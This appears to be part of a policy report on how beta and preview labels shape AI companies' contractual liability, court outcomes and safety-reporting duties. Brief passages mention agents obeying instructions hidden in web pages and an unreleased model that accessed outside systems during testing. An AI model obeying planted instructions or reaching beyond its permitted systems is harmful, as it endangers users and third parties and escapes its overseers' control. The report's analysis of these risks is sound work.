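The best evidence on how beta labels and warnings affect users' caution comes from video games. On Steam, the largest online game shop, developers can sell an unfinished game as "early access", and they must disclose any use of generative AI. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) compared reviews of games that disclosed generative AI with reviews of games that used procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds by rules.

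| Share of reviews recommending the game | Early access | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Games disclosing generative AI | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Games with procedural generation | 85.8% | 86.8% |

Bazzaz and Cooper call early access a "protective framing" for generative AI. Players may well forgive an ugly AI-made picture if they expect an artist to replace it later. But the label doesn't seem to make players more forgiving in general, since the procedural games were rated slightly lower in early access.

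Price, rather than the early-access label, could explain the gap in recommendations between early-access AI games and other AI games. Players recommended paid AI games in 78.9 per cent of reviews and free ones in only 50.1 per cent. If, hypothetically, free games made up about 4 per cent of the early-access reviews and 46 per cent of the others, that alone would produce the whole gap. People who buy an unfinished game may also be keener on it to begin with.

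It does no harm when users forgive an extra finger in a drawing, but when a product can lose someone's money, forgiving users may put up with a fault they should have reported. Lower expectations may also help a company in court, whether or not they made anyone more careful.

Labels may influence the decision to adopt a product more than how people use it afterwards. Google dropped its beta label to win over corporate buyers. A business can read the terms, ask what "beta" means and wait a year. An engineer can follow Google Cloud's "test environments only" rule for previews once, when setting up the system. Someone asking a chatbot about chest pain at midnight has much less time to work out what "preview" means.

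## Beta terms and liability for harm

"Beta" has no fixed meaning in everyday use, but in a contract the label can change what a company owes for harm, even if no user notices it. The fifth premise is that a company keeps its own duties when it launches an unfinished product.

### Preview terms at four companies

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, beta services include anything the company offers as an alpha, preview, early access or beta. OpenAI supplies them "as-is", so the customer accepts any faults. As far as the law allows, it disclaims all warranties (legal promises about quality), including any promise that customers' data will be secure. It also excludes beta services from its indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses from certain legal claims).

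The other large providers offer businesses similar terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for a beta to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A firm that spends $500,000 a year on Claude could therefore recover at most $1,000 for harm from a beta feature. Google Cloud sets its limit for previews at $25,000 or less, with exceptions such as death or injury from negligence. In its business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI accepted "no liability" for beta services. A version dated 1 January 2026 had the same clause, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks contract terms.

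| | Labels covered | Use in live products | Cover for copyright claims | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alpha, beta, preview, early access | Not banned by the beta clause | None | No liability, in the January 2026 business terms |
| Google Cloud | Alpha, beta, preview, early access, experimental | Banned for generative AI previews, with many exemptions | None | $25,000 or less |
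| Microsoft | Preview, beta, other pre-release | Banned for "experimental" and other early previews | None for early previews | No separate figure in its preview terms |
| Anthropic | Beta, preview, pre-release and similar | "May not be suitable" | None promised | $1,000 or less |

Microsoft is the only one of the four to treat some labels more strictly than others. Customers may use a product marked "frontier", "research" or "experimental" only for internal tests, and must keep what they learn confidential. For ordinary previews of AI models, Microsoft warns of unexpected behaviour, including a higher risk of harmful output and weaker resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. This warning is more useful than the word "preview", but it is in a legal document that few users will open.

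The ban on live use makes the rest of the terms easier to defend. A company that hasn't finished measuring a product's faults can't easily price the risk of covering them, and a customer who tests it on invented data has little to lose. But under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, the testing-only rule doesn't apply to a long list of models on its main AI platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and all paid generative AI previews. Businesses can sell products built on these models, but they still don't get an indemnity.

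In May 2026, Google amended its terms to clarify that its unrelated commitments for a generally available service apply even when the service includes a preview model. Google still supplies the preview model itself without an indemnity.

Some contracts also make the tester cover the provider's losses from other people's claims. A Google Cloud agreement for test products, last modified in January 2023, requires this to the extent that the claims arise from the customer's use of the product. Outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the customer's only remedy against Google for harm from the test product is to leave the programme.

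### Agents and emergency calls

Other clauses shift responsibility to users whether or not the product has a release label. OpenAI makes users responsible for what its long-running agents, called dots, do and share on their behalf. Users must set limits, review the agents' actions and watch their accounts. If an agent makes a wrong payment, the user has to raise it promptly with the bank or payment company.

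It is reasonable to hold users responsible for the instructions they give. If someone tells an agent to buy 100 chairs and it does, OpenAI shouldn't have to pay for them. The clause is harder to justify when an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. The user may have been careful, and OpenAI can do far more than the user to make the agent resist such attacks.

Under Microsoft's terms, customers bear the risk of using its online services where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. They must cover Microsoft's costs if anyone sues, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent, and the usual limits on liability don't apply to this obligation. A hospital supplier that builds a tool on a finished Microsoft service therefore takes on more potential liability than a firm that tests a preview on holiday photos.

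Microsoft's preview terms include an example of a proper warning. Previews of its communication service can't connect emergency calls, and Microsoft requires its customers to tell their own users so "prominently and clearly". A user who reads that warning knows what will fail and that they need another phone. Microsoft also shifts the loss to its customers by making them cover any claims that result.

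### A copyright claim before and after general availability

Suppose a marketing agency makes a picture with an OpenAI tool, and a photographer sues, claiming the picture copies one of hers. The agency settles for $300,000 and spends $100,000 on lawyers (both figures are invented).

If the tool was generally available through OpenAI's API, OpenAI's output indemnity could cover the whole $400,000. If it was a preview, the agency pays the full amount itself, even though the picture, the photographer and the legal claim are the same.

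OpenAI may not pay a claim even when the product is generally available. The indemnity excludes cases where the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe someone's rights, or where the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features. It also excludes claims that arise from output the customer modified. Agencies routinely make edits such as adding a client's logo to an image, and on a literal reading, even that may lose them the indemnity.

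The agency might instead sue the provider, arguing that the preview was faulty, but with an "as-is" product it may have no promise to rely on. If it won, the agency could recover at most $25,000 under Google's liability limit, or about 6 per cent of its loss, and $1,000 under Anthropic's, or 0.25 per cent.

Whether an indemnity covers an AI-generated picture probably depends more on when the customer made it than on when someone sues over it. Google Cloud's indemnity covers the "generally available versions" of models such as Gemini and Imagen. If a firm makes 1,000 product pictures with a preview model in March and the model becomes generally available in September, those pictures may still not be covered. The firm would then have to make them again or accept the risk.

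These indemnities are also narrow. OpenAI's output indemnity covers intellectual property claims. If a chatbot gives an accountancy firm the wrong tax deadline and the firm's client sues, the indemnity doesn't apply, either before or after general availability. Nor does it cover most of the harms that worry people about AI products, such as bad advice, deleted files and injuries. The end of a beta mainly gives a business protection from copyright claims, a higher limit on damages and firmer promises about service.

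Even so, shifting this kind of loss to customers can affect how hard a provider works to prevent it. Suppose that 10,000 businesses use an image tool and 1 in 1,000 of them faces a $400,000 claim each year, for a total of $4 million. A provider that has promised to cover these claims has good reason to spend $1 million on a filter that would stop most of them. Under preview terms, each customer instead bears an expected loss of only $400 a year, which is too little to pay for any investigation, and no customer can change the model. The provider would still get some benefit from the filter, since lawsuits drive customers away and photographers may sue the provider directly.

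### Consumers already get the product "as is"

For an individual in the United States, a beta label changes little in the contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide all its consumer services "as is", finished or not. They limit the company's liability to $100 or what the person paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who has paid $200 a month for a year, the limit is $2,400. If a fault in the finance feature cost that subscriber $30,000, the limit would leave them with 92 per cent of the loss, whether or not the feature was labelled a "preview".

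The same terms require most disputes to go to private arbitration, with each user's case heard separately. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still take a small claim to court. Individual arbitration is a particular obstacle when a fault costs 100,000 people $50 each, because hardly anyone will bring a case for $50.

A user's claim for harm depends much more on where they live than on the beta label, so an American and a Belgian who suffer the same loss from the same preview could have very different claims. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. In them, the company promises reasonable skill and care, accepts that it can't remove consumers' statutory rights, and lets consumers sue in their local courts. It also accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaking the terms or that was reasonably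 foreseeable, though it words this as an exception to a general disclaimer.

OpenAI's European terms also incorporate the beta clause, which takes priority over them if they conflict. But the clause applies only as far as the law permits, and European law permits much less of it.

### What a contract can't settle

A contract binds the people who agree to it. The photographer in the example never accepted OpenAI's terms, and a pedestrian hit by a car or a woman whose photograph a stranger alters hasn't accepted the provider's terms either. The customer may have agreed to repay the provider for such claims, but that agreement only determines which of them pays and doesn't take away the bystander's right to sue.

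Courts also refuse to enforce some promises between the parties to a contract. The rules differ between countries and American states, but many limit a company's ability to avoid liability for physical injury to consumers. Courts rely mainly on four legal ideas in these cases.

**Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. The claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused their loss. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care as a comparison in 1947:

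*a company should take a precaution if its cost < chance of harm × size of harm*

If a fault has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm and repairing it costs $1 million, the expected harm is $2 million, so the company should make the repair. If a beta label made users careful enough to cut the expected harm by 8 per cent, $1.84 million would remain, and the repair would still be worth making. A label can help to show that the company took some care, but also that it knew the product was unfinished.

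A defective design claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A beta label has little bearing on that question, since a confirmation step before an agent deletes files is as feasible in a beta as in a full release. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The label could lower those expectations, though people who expect a few bugs don't necessarily expect danger.

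In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. The word "beta" is weak evidence of such a warning, and Microsoft's notice about emergency calls would be much stronger evidence. Even a good warning doesn't generally excuse a company from making a safer design when one is reasonably available.

In an **assumption of risk** defence, the company argues that the injured person knew about a particular danger and freely accepted it. Clicking past the word "beta" is poor evidence of that, and bystanders do not accept any risk by walking past. A tester who had read that the software might steer into oncoming traffic, and who switched it on to test this, has a weaker claim. Many American states now treat such behaviour as a share of the fault, which reduces the damages without always ending the claim.

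### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI most clearly in a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

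In May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI had warned users that the product could produce false information. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI had the degree of fault the law requires, and that he had no damages to recover.

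OpenAI's terms and warnings helped to defeat Walters's defamation claim, even though he had not agreed to the terms or seen the warnings. The harm in defamation depends on what readers believe, so a warning that stops the reader from believing a false statement also protects the person the statement is about. A warning to a driver would not protect a pedestrian in the same way, because the pedestrian's injuries don't depend on what the driver had read.

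The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. It came from a trial court, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it rested on several independent grounds. Riehl was also unusually able to check the chatbot's output, because he had the real lawsuit in front of him. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if an employer asked its chatbot about a job applicant and quietly rejected them over a false answer.

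### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn families.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go forward, including those for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

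This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. It did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, so no jury will decide those questions in her case.

Character.AI displayed a reminder in its chats that everything the characters said was made up. The reminder addressed whether the characters' statements were true, but Garcia's complaint was about what the relationship did to her son. The early ruling shows that a disclaimer doesn't automatically end a case about design. The settlement leaves open whether such a reminder is adequate for a child who has grown attached to a character.

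### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has decided a case about a feature with a beta label. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

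At the time, Tesla called Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, a beta feature and told drivers to stay attentive. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, especially because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' side argued that Tesla had encouraged too much trust in Autopilot and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

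In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share:

*0.33 × $129 million = about $42.6 million*

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

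The warnings may well have helped Tesla, since the jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame, but they did not clear the company. We can't tell from the verdict how much weight the jurors gave to the word "beta", because they also had the manual, the driver's use of the accelerator and Tesla's public statements to consider. The case does show that warning users has limits as a way to protect bystanders. A technical restriction that kept Autopilot off that road would have protected Benavides Leon and Angulo whether or not McGee was paying attention.

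### When a state sues

State attorneys general aren't parties to a user's contract, so it doesn't limit the claims they can bring, and an arbitration clause in it generally doesn't bind them. They can also ask a court to change how a company does business, while an injured user mostly wants compensation.

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, Tech Policy Press reported in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for users of different ages. No court has yet upheld the allegations on the full evidence, but the legal theory matters for any company that relies on warnings.

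A deception case depends on the overall impression that a company gave the public, so a disclaimer in the terms may not excuse a misleading advertisement. The disclaimer could even hurt the company, because it suggests that the company knew about a risk that its marketing played down. A company that calls a product a beta in its contract and a trusted companion in its advertising can expect the other side to quote both phrases in court.

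### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has gone further than most American courts in treating software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems that a company runs on its own servers. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new directive.

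An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and the needs of its intended users.

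A label or warning is part of a product's presentation, so courts can consider it when deciding whether the product is defective. But according to the directive's introductory text, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a company can't lower it just by listing everything that might go wrong. A beta label may lead people to expect a clumsy menu, but it doesn't entitle the company to sell them a dangerous product.

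The directive also bars companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. Where it applies, clauses such as "as-is", "use at your own risk" and a $100 limit have no effect on the injured person's claim.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. A family might have a claim, for example, if a browser agent deleted their only copies of their photographs. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a family that received bad investment advice from a finance preview would have to rely on other law. Companies can't claim, because the right belongs only to natural persons.

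Two features should help claimants in cases involving complicated AI systems. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows this is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

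Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It fits a beta launch badly because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the company had found out so far. If 300 more hours of laboratory conversation would have revealed a fault, the fault was discoverable and the defence does not apply.

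The directive would also divide the loss in the Tesla case differently. When a defect and a third party's act both contribute to an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover a share from the third party afterwards. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, but the directive wouldn't have added the $200 million in punitive damages. European courts usually award far less for such injuries, so only the proportions are worth comparing. Tesla would also have carried the risk that the driver couldn't pay.

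Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. Delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person there may still have to rely on rules written for physical products.

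The new directive doesn't bind Britain. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old one, and likewise stops producers from contracting out of liability for defective products. It is doubtful whether the Act covers software that isn't supplied as part of a physical object. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the subject.

### Buying a beta in Europe

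Product liability covers damage, while consumer law also covers products that don't work properly. Consumer law gives companies a fair way to sell unfinished software, as long as they are specific about what is unfinished.

Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a consumer can expect a digital product to be fit for its usual purposes and to have the qualities normal for its type. If it doesn't meet that standard, the company must fix it, and if that fails, the consumer can get some money back or end the contract. The rules can also cover a free product if the consumer provides personal data and the company uses that data for more than supplying the service. Many free AI betas could meet that condition, because learning from users' conversations is part of their purpose.

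A company can depart from the normal standard only if it tells the consumer before the contract that a particular characteristic falls short of that standard, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A general beta clause in the terms is not enough. A checkbox next to the sentence "Balances may be up to two days out of date" would be much more likely to meet the requirement.

Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that somebody pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. A defect doesn't make the quality unsatisfactory if the seller specifically pointed it out before the purchase, but a vague warning may not be enough. If a court treats a hosted chatbot as a service, the company must supply it with reasonable care and skill. The company can't use its terms to exclude these rights or its liability for death or injury caused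 by negligence.

In Britain, users of free products have weaker rights to quality. But if digital content supplied under a contract damages a consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the company can be liable even if the consumer paid nothing.

### Business customers, consumers and bystanders

For business customers, the fifth premise mostly fails. Preview terms remove indemnities and limit the provider's liability, sometimes to $1,000, and courts are more willing to enforce contract terms against companies than against consumers. These terms are fair for a business running a real test that involves no customers, but a poor deal for one that has built a preview model into something it sells. Such a business can at least read the terms, negotiate, buy insurance or wait for general availability, and it should keep a record of which model version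 produced each output.

Consumers' chances of recovering damages depend mainly on where they live and what kind of harm they suffer. The beta label alone makes little difference in either the US or Europe. An American with a financial loss faces an "as is" clause, a low liability cap and arbitration whether or not the product is a beta. An American with a physical injury has better prospects, because product liability law restricts what the company can disclaim. Europeans keep more of their rights in both situations, and a company that wants to sell them an unfinished product has to explain what is unfinished.

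Bystanders keep their claims because they never agreed to the beta terms. Warnings to users can still weaken those claims, as they did in Walters's case, and in some American states the user's share of the blame can reduce what the company has to pay. The larger difficulty is that someone who loses a job because of a false statement in a private chat may never learn that the chat took place. The company still has a duty to that person, but it faces little risk of a claim.

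## Whether a preview counts as a release under safety policies and laws

Courts usually deal with an AI product after it has hurt somebody, but companies also have duties before then, such as testing a model, assessing its risks and publishing the results. Some are legal requirements, and others are voluntary promises. Many fall due when a company "releases" or "deploys" a model, so the fifth premise also depends on whether a preview counts as a release.

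If a preview doesn't count as a release, a company can launch sooner by calling a product experimental. Suppose a safety report is due at release and takes three weeks to write. The company can hold the model back for three weeks while a rival signs up customers, or it can open the model today as an experiment and publish the report later. If it chooses the experiment, outsiders will learn of any serious risk in the report only after the public has started using the model, when it is too late to argue for a delay. This is true even if the tests are equally thorough in both cases.

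### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

On 25 March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Within days Google opened it to hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

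Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests but had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch, when Google would publish the card. That would be a reasonable way to run a small pilot, but it poorly describes the release of a model that anyone could use for free.

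Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called it "meager" and "worrisome". According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a more detailed report with the final version. The model reached general availability on 17 June, 84 days after launch, and the public would have waited until then for any card if Google had kept to the timetable that Doshi described.

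In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), came from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. It argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not free Google from its safety obligations.

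The dispute concerns two promises. In July 2023 Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to test models before deploying them, to be open about the process and to disclose whether governments had taken part. Google's defence is strongest on testing, because it said it had run the tests and nobody has shown otherwise. Its defence is weaker on publication, because a model open to every free user is a public release in any ordinary sense. But neither promise set a deadline for the report, which gave Google some grounds to call the accusation inaccurate.

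According to PauseAI, Google also refused at first to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part in testing. The institute had not received the model before launch.

In April, Google said the model card was missing because the model was "experimental", but in May it described its switch from that label to "preview" as just a name change.

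### Deep research and its late system card

OpenAI had already faced a smaller dispute of this kind over deep research. It launched the tool for Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 and said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that Plus and Team users would get it "next". It published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the tool to its other paying customers.

Critics noticed the gap immediately. *We're in Deep Research*, an essay from that month, pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for a smaller model, o3-mini, two days before the launch, but seemed not to have tested that model with deep research. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, objected that OpenAI had committed to publishing a card only when it widened access to Plus users, and asked whether OpenAI assumed that Pro users posed no risk. A $200 subscription is a weak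 reason to assume that, since criminals were willing to pay for Claude Code.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company carried out "rigorous safety testing" before giving the tool to Pro users, then used the time before the wider release for more human and automated tests. This is a sensible use of a staged release and a better explanation than Google's, because the first group really was limited. However, the card also says that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which outsiders might reasonably have wanted to know before the first customers got access.

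Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promised to keep publishing the company's findings "with each frontier model release", and listed deep research among the releases for which it had done so. Either OpenAI counted the extension to Plus as the release, or it counted findings published 23 days after the release as published "with" it, and the promise would be hard to break on either reading.

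A company can publish a full report at the start of a limited release, even one labelled a preview. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only about 50 organisations were being given the model. It also published the attack rates for Claude for Chrome at the start of the pilot, when they looked worst.

### What the companies count as deployment

The largest developers have written policies for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The duties in these policies depend heavily on the meaning of "deploy", which the companies leave largely undefined.

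OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". In it, OpenAI promises system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", but defines neither "deployed" nor "launches". Giving a model to twenty outside partners would presumably count as deploying it externally. As with deep research, it is unclear whether the model "launches" when those partners get it or when the public does.

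Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the terms "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" but defines neither. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and on any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by committing sabotage themselves or by automating AI research. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, that model gets a separate analysis. An internal model gets one within 30 days if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater risks of those kinds.

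A model that 20 partners use is neither clearly public nor clearly internal. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, but its safety policy doesn't clearly require it to report on such a model. The earlier, October 2024 version of the policy addressed partial access more directly. Under its stricter safety standard, systems open to everyone had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, while systems limited to internal use or sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead.

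Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, which was in force during the Gemini dispute, if a model reached a danger threshold, an internal body had to approve its safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptable, before "general availability". The company could therefore release an experimental version to hundreds of millions of people before that approval. In September 2025, Google DeepMind described the review as coming before external launches and extended it to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. External launch is a better trigger for review because it doesn't depend on what the company calls the product.

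Safety rules that take effect at release can come too late, even if the earliest preview counts as a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. A waitlist or paywall could not have protected the owners of those outside systems, because the model had no customers.

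### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives a clearer answer for advanced AI models. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". The definition doesn't mention price, the number of users or a release label. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

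A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains the required information can serve as the report.

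If the law had applied in early 2025 and both models were large enough, Google's report would have been due on 25 March and OpenAI's on 2 February. Neither Google's "experimental" label nor OpenAI's Pro paywall would have delayed either deadline.

Under the law, a developer doesn't deploy a model by giving it to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exclusion clearly covers a firm that the developer hires to attack the model, but probably not a $200 subscriber who wants a report on the car industry, even if the developer wants feedback.

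The case of 20 partners is harder, because the company and its partners may have different purposes and the definition doesn't specify whose counts. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was partly a test of its safeguards, but the organisations that received the model may have cared much more about using it for their own work. A company claiming the exclusion would have a better argument if it required partners to complete set tests and send back the results than if it simply let them use the model.

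SB 53 also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but the agency can learn from them about a dangerous model before it has customers.

### Testing and supply in the EU

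The EU's AI Act separates development from "placing on the market", which means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free beta can therefore count as placed on the market. Companies usually hope to earn money from a free product eventually, or from something they sell alongside it, so they would struggle to argue that the activity isn't commercial.

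The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. To test a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, in those conditions, the provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Tests under these rules are much closer to real experiments than most of the products that AI companies offer the public as "experiments". The rules don't apply to ordinary chatbots, and a company can't use them to claim that a general-purpose model is not yet on the market while selling subscriptions to it.

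The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to sending the European Commission's AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market. The Commission can enforce the Act's duties on these models from August 2026.

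Under EU law, where a preview is offered matters more than whether it is called a preview. OpenAI's finance preview was open only to Americans, so it did not put the product on the EU market. A company can postpone its European duties by launching elsewhere first, but Europeans aren't using the product during the delay, unlike the free users of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Four kinds of launch

The table applies these rules to a new model that is large enough to fall under both laws and comes from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The companies don't define their terms, so filling in their columns required some interpretation.

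| Launch | SB 53 | EU AI Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal trial | No public report, but summaries of any internal risk assessments go to the state | Usually not on the market | Covered "in some cases" | Covered if certain risks are significantly greater than before |
| 20 selected partners | Report due, unless they mainly develop or evaluate the model | Probably on the market if the partners use it for their own business in the EU | Probably covered | Unclear |
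| Paid preview | Report due | On the market once people in the EU can buy it | Covered | Probably covered as public |
| Free public beta | Report due | On the market once it is available in the EU, if the activity is commercial | Covered | Covered as public |

A preview label changes none of these answers. It could help slightly as evidence that 20 partners were really evaluating the model, but the company would need to show that they were.

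However, the table only covers new models, and most of the previews in this report were new features. If OpenAI gives an already public model access to people's bank accounts, it hasn't deployed a new model, so SB 53 doesn't require a new report unless OpenAI has substantially modified the model. The risk to the user may still have changed completely, since the same wrong answer can now be based on the user's real balance.

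The harms also have to be extreme. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve particular dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping control. Flattery, bad financial advice and sexualised pictures of strangers fall outside that definition. A company could therefore meet every duty in the table without publishing anything about the faults most early users will encounter.

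### Snapchat's My AI

Data protection law applies more broadly. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people, particularly if it uses new technology. The duty covers features as well as models, and it depends on the use of people's data, however few people are involved and whatever the company calls the product.

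Snap built Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, on OpenAI's technology and launched it on 27 February 2023 for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid plan. Snap's *Say Hi to My AI* (2023) called the chatbot an "experimental feature", warned users about its "many deficiencies" and added "sorry in advance!" On 19 April, Snap opened it to all users in Britain, still describing it as experimental in a message that Tietz (2023) quoted.

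Snap's first risk assessment was dated 24 February, three days before the subscriber launch, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after the general release. In May it asked informally for the risk assessment, but Snap declined, saying this was a "live document" it was still updating. The ICO then used its legal powers to demand every version.

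In a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before the subscriber launch on 27 February. It therefore made no allowance for the experimental label or the paywall. Among other faults, the ICO thought Snap had failed to examine how generative AI changed the personal data it handled, or to assess the risks of targeting 13- to 17-year-olds with marketing. Snap had also removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information, and its assessment did not explain why.

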